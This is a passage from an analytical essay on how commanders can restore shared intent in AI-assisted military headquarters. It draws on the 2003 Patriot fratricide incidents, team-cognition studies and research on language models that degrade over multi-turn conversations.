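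These tools depend on information about one's own side as well as the enemy. A publication from the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2024) criticizes joint doctrine for giving minimal attention to how requirements for information about friendly forces link to decision points. The Gettysburg incident shows why this information matters. TWZ reports that a working IFF system would have properly identified the jets, but the people on watch didn't know the ship's system wasn't working. In an AI-enabled headquarters, these requirements should also cover the state of the software and its data feeds.

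### When intervening is worth the cost

Meeting the timing condition shows that a measure could work, but the commander still has to judge whether it is worth the cost. A simple rule is to act when

*p × q × L > C*

Here *p* is the probability that coherence is lost, *q* the probability that the measure repairs it in time, *L* the loss avoided and *C* what the commander gives up by intervening. The measure avoids the loss only if coherence has been lost and the repair works, so the left side is the loss she can expect to avoid. She gives up *C* whether or not the measure helps. If the timing condition fails, *q* is zero, and the measure isn't worth using however certain she is of the problem.

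In another invented example, a commander suspects that her staff and the software are referring to different convoys. She puts *p* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.6. On whatever common scale she uses for lives, equipment and the mission, *L* is 200 and *C* is 20. The left side is 0.3 × 0.6 × 200 = 36, which is more than 20, so she should intervene even though there is a 70% chance that nothing is wrong. With the same *q*, *L* and *C*, she should intervene whenever *p* is above one in six.

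Suppose she waits for better evidence instead. The signs get worse and *p* rises to 0.9, but by then the convoy is close to the guns and *q* has fallen to 0.1. The left side is now 18, so the measure is no longer worth taking, even though she is nearly certain of the problem.

Waiting can be worthwhile because it may show that the suspicion was false and that no intervention is needed. In the example, acting at once is worth 16 on average, which is the expected benefit of 36 minus the 20 lost by intervening. If waiting would settle the question completely, it does better than acting at once only if *q* is still above about 0.37 when the answer comes. The commander should therefore ask how quickly her chance of repair is shrinking. The crew of the second Super Hornet faced a similar choice. "Give it one more second," the pilot said, with his hand on the ejection handle. In that second the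 missile's motor burned out, and they landed safely. They were lucky, and waiting was reasonable only because they could still eject a second later.

*L* should include only what the commander can still save. After the first missile hit, that meant the remaining jets and their crews. *C* can also be irreversible. Houthi forces had tried to engage Navy assets more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart in the investigation, so a cruiser that held all its fire risked letting a real missile through. A hold limited to the doubtful tracks would have cost much less. (Delay also changes how many errors people make, so *C* isn't simply the number of minutes lost.)

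### Can anyone estimate this under fire?

One objection is that commanders under fire cannot estimate any of these quantities. The investigators found that the Gettysburg's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it. A commander in that position needs the estimate because he is confused, but the same confusion makes it unreliable, and he can't say whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.5. Putting lives and military objectives on one scale is also difficult, even without the pressure of combat.

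I think this objection rules out doing the arithmetic during an engagement, but the rule still holds, because a commander can do most of it beforehand and turn the result into a trigger, which is an observable event with an agreed response that the staff can rehearse. For example: "If any friendly aircraft reports that we are firing at it, the watch officer holds missile fire against unidentified tracks for 60 seconds without asking permission." Nobody has to estimate *p* at that moment, because the commander has already judged that such a report puts *p* above the threshold. The trigger also removes most of the time needed to decide.

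Officers who write about planning give similar advice. The Company Leader's *Commander’s Decisions* (2020) recommends naming the commander's likely decisions in the first guidance to the staff, so that nobody skips them later. The staff can then put them in a decision support matrix, which links events on the battlefield to the decisions they require. From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022) includes such a matrix among the products commanders use to track a fight and make decisions. Both articles give advice from experience, and neither concerns AI.

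Triggers cover only the failures that someone anticipated, and a trigger based on an IFF fault would not have helped aboard the Gettysburg because the people on watch didn't know about the fault. An enemy who learns that a radio call stops American missiles can also make the call himself. The staff can reduce that risk by requiring authentication, which takes time, or by keeping the automatic hold short and letting only the commander extend it.

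## Restating the commander's intent

Once a trigger fires or signs of incoherence accumulate, the commander's least disruptive option is re-briefing, which means restating the operation's purpose, end state and limits while it is under way. The operation doesn't have to stop, so the main drawback is the time it takes. Re-briefing can help bring actions back in line with intent and partly restore people's shared understanding, but it doesn't correct the misidentification of an object. The crew of the Gettysburg presumably knew that they were there to protect the carrier, and they still mistook its returning jets for threats.

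A re-briefing explains again what units' tasks are for. Changing the tasks takes a new order, though a re-briefing often shows that one is needed. Rules of engagement, which usually come from a higher headquarters, set out when and against what a unit may use force. A commander can use a re-briefing to discourage a shot that the rules allow, but not to permit one that they forbid. If the rules allow the brigade at the river to fire on any launcher it identifies, its commander can still say that destroying a launcher on the bridge isn't worth losing the bridge.

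### How a re-briefing works

Suppose that at ten o'clock the brigade learns that the relief column will arrive at two instead of noon, and that the enemy has driven a missile launcher onto the bridge. The software has just put the launcher at the top of its target list. The re-briefing has four steps:

1. The commander states what has changed: the column is two hours late, and there is a launcher on the bridge.
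2. She restates the purpose: the column has to be able to cross when it arrives.
3. She names what must not happen: nobody fires anything that could bring the bridge down, whatever is standing on it.
4. Each subordinate says back what he or she will do, and why.

The news comes first because people need it to judge whether the old purpose still makes sense. People under pressure are most likely to skip the last step. If the artillery officer answers "protect the bridge", the commander learns only that he received the message. Suppose he instead answers that he will shell the eastern ramp to trap the launcher, because the column isn't due until two. The column couldn't get past a cratered ramp, so the commander has found a misunderstanding while she can still correct it.

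Armies call these exchanges confirmation briefs and back-briefs. Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me*, by a former US battalion commander who led an 850-soldier task force in Iraq in 2007, presents both as companions to the statement of intent. In a confirmation brief, subordinates tell the commander immediately after receiving an order how they understand the intent, their own task and its place among the others. In a back-brief, they explain how they will carry out the task after they have made a plan. There is rarely time for a full back-brief during an operation, so the fourth step is closer to a confirmation brief.

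A fragmentary order changes part of an existing order and leaves the rest in force. If the artillery's standing task is to destroy every launcher it finds, the re-briefing has exposed a conflict, and the commander should send a fragmentary order exempting launchers on the bridge until the column has crossed.

There may not be time for this exchange. If the commander speaks for 40 seconds and each of six subordinates answers for 20, it lasts 160 seconds. That is longer than the 150 seconds available in the earlier air-defence example, but a tiny fraction of the target list's 72 hours. Units may also be out of contact. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that the more likely a force is to lose its communications, the more its commanders need to give it a clear intent at the outset.

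### Whether subordinates decide as the commander intended

The most direct evidence comes from serving officers. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel, described a study of four active-duty battalions in *Military Review* (2000). He and the safety researcher David Woods also wrote about the problem in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000).

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the companies couldn't complete their task but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the second, they had completed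 their task easily and had to decide what to do next. In both situations, the statement of intent contained enough information to work out what to do.

The battalion commanders said what they expected each subordinate to do, then judged whether the subordinates' decisions matched. They counted 17 of the 32 decisions as matches, or 53%. In three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In three others, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the count falls to 11 of 32, or 34%. How long the officers had worked together, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference.

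All the company commanders had given a back-brief before the test. A back-brief on a plan evidently doesn't show what a subordinate will do once the plan fails. The commander at the river would learn more by asking about a case outside the plan, such as what the artillery will do if the column arrives an hour early.

Company commanders whose decisions matched the intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting. Those whose decisions didn't match generally didn't refer to the statement. This gives some support to re-briefing, since officers who have stopped thinking about the purpose might act on it if they heard it again. But re-briefing wouldn't have fixed every error. One officer decided to reposition his company when there was no time, and the enemy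 would have caught it in the flank. A few wouldn't act without more information.

The study involved only 16 company commanders and had no comparison group. Its standard was the superior's own answer, which may not have been the best one. The study also tested preparation, and nobody restated the intent after the situation reports arrived. It therefore documents a failure that a re-briefing should repair, but it did not test whether one does.

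Part of the trouble may lie in how commanders write their intent. Gary Klein, whose work Shattuck cites, collected 97 statements of intent ranging from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck quotes a long one in which a brigade commander told each unit how to do its job, which left the units little freedom if the method failed. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, he replied, with some irritation, that another task force wouldn't get through unless this battalion did its part. Shattuck considers this reply, which took a few seconds, arguably clearer than the written version.

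Subordinates who know the commander's purpose can still fail to coordinate. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a destination, a route and 48 hours, and told them not to signal for reinforcements. On one occasion a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed a lack of strong control. Subordinates in a re-briefing should therefore hear one another's answers, so a shared radio net works better than a series of private calls.

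### Briefings and reflection in laboratory teams

Two experiments with simulated military tasks come closer to showing cause and effect, because the researchers chose which teams received help. *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu, 2000) studied 237 undergraduates in 79 three-person tank platoons in a simple simulation. The experiment varied whether teams received leader briefings or training in working together, or both or neither, and whether the environment was routine or new to them. The briefings and the training each changed members' mental models, their understanding of how the team should do its work. Better mental models led to better communication and performance, and they predicted performance more strongly in the new environment than in the routine one.

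That last result fits the case for restating intent, because shared understanding seems to matter most in unfamiliar conditions. But it concerns how strongly understanding predicted performance, and doesn't show that a briefing itself helps more in a crisis. The briefings also prepared teams for the task rather than helping teams that were already confused.

In *Getting groups to develop good strategies*, Gurtner, Semmer and Nägele (2007) intervened after teams had begun to work. Each of the 49 teams had a commander and two specialists, who communicated by e-mail and watched a simulated airspace for seven 15-minute shifts. The teams met twice, a week apart. At the start of the second meeting, members of some teams reflected individually on how they had been working, other teams reflected as a group, and control teams did neither.

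Reflection improved performance, partly because teams communicated and carried out better strategies and partly because members' mental models became more alike. Individual reflection worked better than group reflection, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Group discussion seems to have made commanders less active, and the teams spent more of it on strategies too general to be useful. This suggests that in a re-briefing, subordinates should first think briefly about their own next action and then report it, instead of joining an open discussion of how things are going.

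Of the three studies, this one comes closest to testing repair, but the teams reflected during a scheduled break, with no enemy moving and no particular failure to correct, and their commanders did not restate their intent. *Directed but Reflecting* (2025), a paper on teams with directive leaders, describes the conditions under which such reflection helps as less well known. None of these experiments tested whether restating intent during a task restores coherence that a team has already lost.

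### Getting a restated intent into the machine

When a commander restates their intent to the unit by radio, the software's ranking stays the same until someone changes its instructions, priorities or settings.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, an Army Research Laboratory paper (McDowell, Novoseller et al., 2024), describes how this might work in a future planning system that generates courses of action. Staff could describe an objective in words, correct a plan ("approach from the opposite direction"), or forbid certain actions, for instance by requiring aircraft to stay between 800 and 1,000 metres above mountains. They could also change the weight given to each criterion, for instance to place more value on capturing an enemy asset or penalise danger to personnel more heavily. The paper reports no tests of these methods.

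The methods aren't interchangeable. Suppose the software at the river scores each target as follows, in invented units:

*score = threat − w × expected damage to the bridge*

The launcher on the bridge has a threat of 9 and an expected damage of 8, while a fuel depot east of the river has a threat of 5 and an expected damage of 0. With *w* at 0, the launcher ranks first, by 9 to 5. If the staff set *w* to 1, the launcher's score drops to 1 and the depot ranks first. But if new intelligence then raises the launcher's threat to 14, its score becomes 6 and it ranks first again, although the commander has said that no target on the bridge justifies destroying the bridge. The staff need a prohibition to enforce a limit of that kind.

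If a prohibition removes the launcher from the list, the commander loses sight of a weapon that threatens her column, which is Talbert's triage trap again. The display should therefore show the launcher and mark it as barred. The prohibition also keeps protecting the launcher after the column has crossed, until somebody lifts it, so each such setting should state its reason and have an expiry time.

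McDowell and colleagues also argue that command practice includes repetition, group discussion and the rewording of ideas because these help people under stress understand one another, and that new technology often replaces these features. If software lets a staff skip the slow conversation in which officers discover that they disagree, the commander may have to deliberately restore some of it.

### Encoding intent in advance

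In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 proposal published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University would have commanders do most of this work before the operation. Like the congressional witnesses, they doubt that final approval secures control, but they add that approving every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape everything the system does.

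They describe the idea in terms of signals. *A(f)* is the system's behaviour, spread over frequencies from slow to fast. Slow components, such as the intent and policy limits, rarely change, while fast ones are reactions to local events. A weighting function, *W(f)*, sets how strongly each component comes through, much as an audio equaliser does, and the result, *S(f)*, is what the system does in practice. If the weight multiplies the behaviour, a fast reaction with a strength of 10 and a weight of 0.2 comes out at 2, while the commander's purpose, with a weight of 1, passes through unchanged.

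The remedy is much less developed than the diagnosis. Annett and Giordano report no test, and they define *S(f)* inconsistently, as the system's actual behaviour in the text and as supervisory constraints in the figure caption. More seriously for a commander who needs to correct course, they treat intent as something that changes slowly, whereas a re-briefing may change it within a minute. They say the weights respond to context, but not how a commander would revise them during a fight or check that the revision had worked. Some fast-changing facts, such as a report that there are children in the building, also matter more than anything else. The weighting function can amplify such reports as well as damp them, but somebody must decide beforehand which ones to amplify.

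Commanders can combine early encoding of their intent with re-briefing. Encoded limits cover decisions that happen too fast for anyone to discuss, and the staff learn from a re-briefing which limits need changing. But if the intent is encoded badly, the error affects every decision at once, with no subordinate who might find it odd and ask about it.

### Repeating instructions to a language model

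Staff can re-brief a language model just by typing the intent again, but the best-known experiment on this suggests that repetition helps without undoing the damage done by giving instructions in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, arithmetic and summarising, and split each into pieces. One task was to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked when he would be ready and then supplied the figures one message at a time.

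Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with the complete instruction. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the loss came mostly from spreading the information over several turns. Models tended to give a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answer when the correct information arrived. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so an intent stated in the middle may get too little.

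Laban and Hayashi then tried two forms of repetition on two OpenAI models and four of the tasks. In one, the user restated everything in a final message. In the other, every new message repeated all the earlier ones. The scores, out of 100, were:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
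| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final restatement recovered about half of the loss (44% for the smaller model and 52% for the larger). Repetition at every turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. Laban and Hayashi call the final restatement unrealistic, because in an ordinary conversation nobody knows which turn will be the last. This is less of a problem for a commander, who can choose when to restate everything.

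The second and fourth rows of the table are the most useful to her staff. In both, the model receives all the pieces together in one message, but in the fourth row that message follows a conversation that has already gone wrong, which lowers the score by 14 to 18 points. A staff that wants a model to follow a restated intent should therefore probably start a new session and write out the whole instruction, instead of adding a correction to the old session. They would have to re-enter any good information from the old session, and they could lose some of it.

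These were civilian tasks, and the later messages added facts without contradicting earlier ones. When a commander changes her purpose, the old purpose stays in the record, which could make the problem worse. The models tested are also old now. A newer paper, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), disputes the cause. It attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability, and reports that its method of closing that gap significantly reduces the loss in a range of models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites other attempted remedies, including resetting the conversation and further training. Nobody seems to have publicly repeated the restatement test on the models that armed forces use today, so the size of the effect in a current headquarters is unknown.

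### When the intent is wrong

Re-briefing a bad intent can lead units to carry it out more effectively. If the relief column has turned south to another crossing, a brigade that understands its purpose perfectly will still defend the wrong bridge. Researchers on teams therefore distinguish between whether members share an understanding and whether that understanding is accurate. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) is a field study of 71 action teams that examined how performance related to both the similarity and the accuracy of members' mental models.

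The first and last steps offer some protection. A commander who has to say what has changed may notice that her purpose depended on the old situation, and a subordinate who has to give a reason may notice that the reason no longer holds. But both steps work only if someone in the conversation knows the missing fact. Without it, reminding the Minab reviewers that the purpose was to paralyse Iran's military would have given them one more reason to approve the strike.

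### When people repeat the words without the meaning

There is better evidence for the objection that subordinates may say the right words and mean something else. In Shattuck's study, some battalion and company commanders disagreed about the definitions of doctrinal terms. An officer who understands "delay" differently from his commander can repeat an order to delay the enemy word for word and then do something the commander never wanted. Short orders can also be misunderstood, as an order to a Patriot battery was in 2003. Commanders can also listen too generously. The three decisions that battalion commanders accepted despite substantial differences suggest that they heard what they hoped to hear.

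This is a good reason to distrust paraphrase, but the say-back is still useful if the commander asks for an action and a reason, and then for a decision in a case nobody has discussed. Two officers with different ideas of "delay" will give different answers when she asks at what point they would fall back. The commander is a poor judge of her own clarity, so a third officer can compare their answers with what she said she expected, as the investigator did in the study.

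The same test works on software. A language model can summarize the new intent well and still rank targets as before, so its summary is weak evidence that anything has changed. The staff should instead run the system on a case with a known answer. If the launcher on the bridge is still at the top of the list and isn't marked as barred, the system isn't applying the restated intent.

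## Slowing the tempo or holding fire

A re-briefing takes minutes that a commander may not have while the guns and the software keep working. She can gain those minutes by slowing the tempo. For example, she can forbid fire onto the river bridge until her staff have tested how the software ranks targets there, while the artillery keeps shelling enemy positions further east.

### Ways of slowing down

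In a tactical pause, a unit stops its planned moves for a stated time to reorganise or check something. The brigade's lead company might stop short of the bridge for 15 minutes, with sentries out and air defences working.

A hold suspends one class of action and can be as narrow as "no fire onto the bridge" or as wide as "no fire at all".

A cap limits how many actions the staff may approve in an hour. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, six reviewers can handle 36 targets an hour. If the software proposes 60 and there is no cap, the reviewers can keep up only by cutting each review to six minutes. With a cap of 36, the backlog grows by 24 an hour, so the commander also has to say which targets the staff should review first and when an unreviewed proposal expires.

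The commander can require a second review before an action goes ahead, preferably with evidence that the first reviewer didn't have. They can limit this requirement to targets near the bridge.

Halting the operation means that the brigade gives up the crossing and the column has to stop or turn back. Under the four milder measures, the purpose and orders stand, and units resume when a condition is met or a set time runs out. But a badly timed pause can also lose the crossing, without anyone having decided to abandon it, if the lead company is still waiting when the column arrives.

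An order to hold should specify the class of action, who can lift the hold, when it expires, and what happens to waiting actions once it ends. Failure to specify the last of these may have led to the death of a US Navy pilot in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of that hold. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked intermittently on the Patriot air-defence system since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement.

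When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to control each step of an engagement. The Army came to rely on automatic mode.

#### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed a British Tornado bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The crew sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer, and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

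The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that an RAF inquiry found eight contributing factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

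The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules among the causes.

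#### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado, units switched their launchers to standby but left the rest of the system in automatic mode, Hawley writes. The radar went on tracking and the software went on selecting targets, but no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system engaged. The effect of the hold depended on two settings:

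| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator orders it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

Because the batteries were in automatic mode, they would not launch until the launchers were readied, but after that they would launch without a human order unless an operator stopped them.

#### The order to make ready

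Soon after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from the area around Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's findings on how the error spread, and Hawley describes the order that followed. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile.
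2. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected the same object and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the others more confident.
3. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare and then wait.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged the track as soon as it became ready.

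Two interceptors hit the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley writes that the tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, in the rush, what readying the launchers would do. The director thought he could still decide whether to fire, but his order to ready the launchers had removed the only thing preventing a launch.

#### Where the accounts disagree

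In the Post's report, Central Command says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and does not mention standby. Riggs (2004) sides with Hawley on the main point in *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Dallas television station. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, and his unnamed sources told him that an officer ordered the launchers "up to operate", which set off an automated launch.

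These versions may describe the same order, since an official summary could reasonably describe an order that fires missiles as an order to launch. But the officer may also have wanted to fire, in which case the hold delayed the launch as intended but failed because the second look repeated the first mistake. Nobody can settle the matter from recorded data because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's recorders were working. I find Hawley's version more likely because his team read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people at the Army's air-defence centre in 2004, as he explains in an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

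In its public summary, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, mentions neither the standby order nor the order to make ready. It blames poor IFF, weak links between air-defence systems, and an operating protocol that was "largely automatic", but warns that there is often too little data to establish exact causes. The full report is classified, so the omission is only weak evidence against Hawley's account. The board recommends more operator oversight and control, which fits his account.

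Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he failed to terminate the engagement after launch. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements can be true if the director's superiors rejected the recommendation. Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight.

The disagreement about what the radar detected is harder to resolve. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system misclassified the jet itself, which is also what Central Command and the Defense Science Board say. In 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor, finding no missile, homed in on the jet. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol of MIT suggested a combination, in which interference between neighbouring radars produced false targets that the software then matched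 with real aircraft.

Whether the track was a misclassified jet or a false track affects what a second look could have achieved. Riggs reports that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. A jet's speed would probably have revealed the error, but a false track might have shown a missile's speed.

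The Defense Science Board lists a third incident after the two shootdowns, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. That incident happened between the shootdowns, in late March. CBS News accordingly described White's death as the third known case in which a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. The commanders who kept the launchers on standby therefore had at least one clear warning, and probably two, that the system was misidentifying aircraft.

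#### Whether a different hold would have worked

The obvious fix is to switch the batteries to semi-automatic mode before readying the launchers. The order would then have done what the tactical director apparently intended, and a person would have had to decide whether to fire. The crews had become so confident that they might have fired anyway, and semi-automatic mode gives too little support against a real ballistic missile.

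Some evidence suggests that people could have caught the error. A battery about 100 miles further south saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change from "unknown" to an enemy missile. Riggs reports that its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery involved in White's death saw 15 missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and officers who had just learned about a shootdown had more reason to doubt the display. Still, the accounts suggest that a delay was useful when people spent it looking at different data.

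After White's death, the Air Force imposed a much stricter hold. Patriot units could no longer fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get authorisation in time. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody found out how much damage the rule would have allowed.

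### How long to pause

The standby order allowed a launch before anyone had taken the second look, and the Air Force's rule could have delayed a necessary launch until it was too late. To choose the length of a hold, a commander has to weigh the benefit of each extra second against the harm it could do.

Let *E(t)* be the expected loss from errors if the crew acts after a pause of length *t*, and *D(t)* the expected loss from acting late. *E* usually falls with time and *D* rises. The commander should go on pausing for as long as

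*the fall in E over the next interval > the rise in D over the same interval*

The best pause is the one that makes *E + D* smallest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a track on a battery's display has a 20% chance of being a friendly aircraft and an 80% chance of being a missile. Shooting down a friendly aircraft would do 100 units of harm, and so would letting a missile through. Without a pause, the crew will certainly fire. Every 10 seconds of checking halves the chance that they would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The chance that the delay lets a real missile through is 2.5% after 10 seconds, 7.5% after 20, 20% after 30 and 50% after 40.

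| Pause | Expected loss from error | Expected loss from lateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 20 seconds | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 30 seconds | 2.5 | 16 | 18.5 |
| 40 seconds | 1.25 | 40 | 41.25 |

The first 10 seconds of checking avoid a loss of 10 and add a loss of 2. The next 10 seconds avoid 5 and add 4, so they are still worthwhile. The 10 after that avoid only 2.5 and add 10, so the crew should stop checking at 20 seconds. A 40-second pause is twice as bad as no pause.

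The result depends heavily on how likely the track is to be friendly. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 1 without a pause and about 3 after 10 seconds, so the crew should fire at once. If the chance is 80%, the best of these pauses is 30 seconds. A crew may therefore need a different rule when friendly aircraft are returning than when none are flying.

I have also assumed in the table that someone uses the pause to check the target. If nobody does, the loss from error stays at 20 and every second of delay makes things worse, unless the target's identity becomes clear anyway, as the Tornado's probably would have. I have assumed too that the crew never mistake a missile for an aircraft after checking. If they sometimes do, longer pauses look a little worse.

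As with any trigger, the commander has to set the length of the pause in advance, for each kind of track and each set of airspace conditions, and make sure the pause ends before the last recall point.

### Whether people use extra time well

Experiments on AI advice give mixed support to the assumption that people make fewer errors when they have more time. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds per case to predict whether a student would pass or fail a course, with an AI model's prediction in front of them. When they had more time, they were more willing to depart from the model's wrong predictions.

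The researchers then gave people more time on cases where the model had low confidence and less on the others. Together with an explanation, this improved joint performance when the model had low confidence and was wrong. A headquarters could likewise give its reviewers more time on low-confidence targets, but this wouldn't help when the system is wrong with high confidence. Riggs's sources described the F/A-18's symbol as a highly credible missile, unlike any false track they had seen, so a rule based on confidence would have given that track the least time.

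In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and several kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance and made some kinds more helpful relative to others. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used it differently from those who didn't. A pause that helps one officer may therefore only delay another.

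In a newer experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without time pressure (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*). AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to overturn an initially correct estimate. Although time pressure did not make this more frequent, it seemed to make the consequences worse, because the experts relied more on the wrong advice.

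Extra time improved decisions mainly when the machine was wrong and the person could see something it had missed. When the machine is right, or the person has no other information, a pause may only delay the same decision. A longer wait might have saved the Tornado's crew, but the Patriot crew had no data link to headquarters and would have had little to consult besides the track itself. All three experiments used civilian tasks, and none had an enemy who benefited from the delay.

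### The dispute over tempo

#### Speed as protection

A fast force can destroy a missile before it lands and hit a launcher before it moves. While a commander spends time checking, the enemy can hide, reload or attack. If she becomes known for long pauses, the enemy can plan around them.

Patriot's record in 2003 supports this view. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Commanders had feared chemical warheads. Some of the nine might have got through if the crews had taken a second look each time, though it is impossible to say how many.

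A later example is Iran's ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar on 23 June 2025. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reports that American and Qatari Patriot batteries defended the base and that no American or Qatari personnel were hurt. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said only two batteries, with roughly 44 American soldiers, had remained to defend the base.

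Hawley spent years warning against the automatic mode, but he also regards too little trust in automation as a failure. In a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together, he thinks operators who insist on examining each one could be overwhelmed and lose the battle.

#### Speed as a way of spreading errors

The argument for slowing the tempo is that a fast system repeats its mistakes before anyone learns of the first one. Suppose that 2% of the entries on a target list are wrong, the staff approve 60 strikes an hour, and news of a bad strike takes 24 hours to come back. By then they will have approved about 29 bad strikes, compared with about seven if they had approved 15 strikes an hour.

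A cap reduces errors only if reviewers use the extra time to find them, or if results come back while there are still strikes to cancel. If the list has only 300 targets, the staff finish it in five hours at the higher rate and in 20 at the lower one, both before the results come back. Unless reviewers catch more errors at the lower rate, both rates produce six bad strikes.

Speed is also more dangerous when targets are rare. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged those nine missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of 13 apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by US units (18%) shot down friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board considered the automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to these conditions.

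#### Where each argument holds

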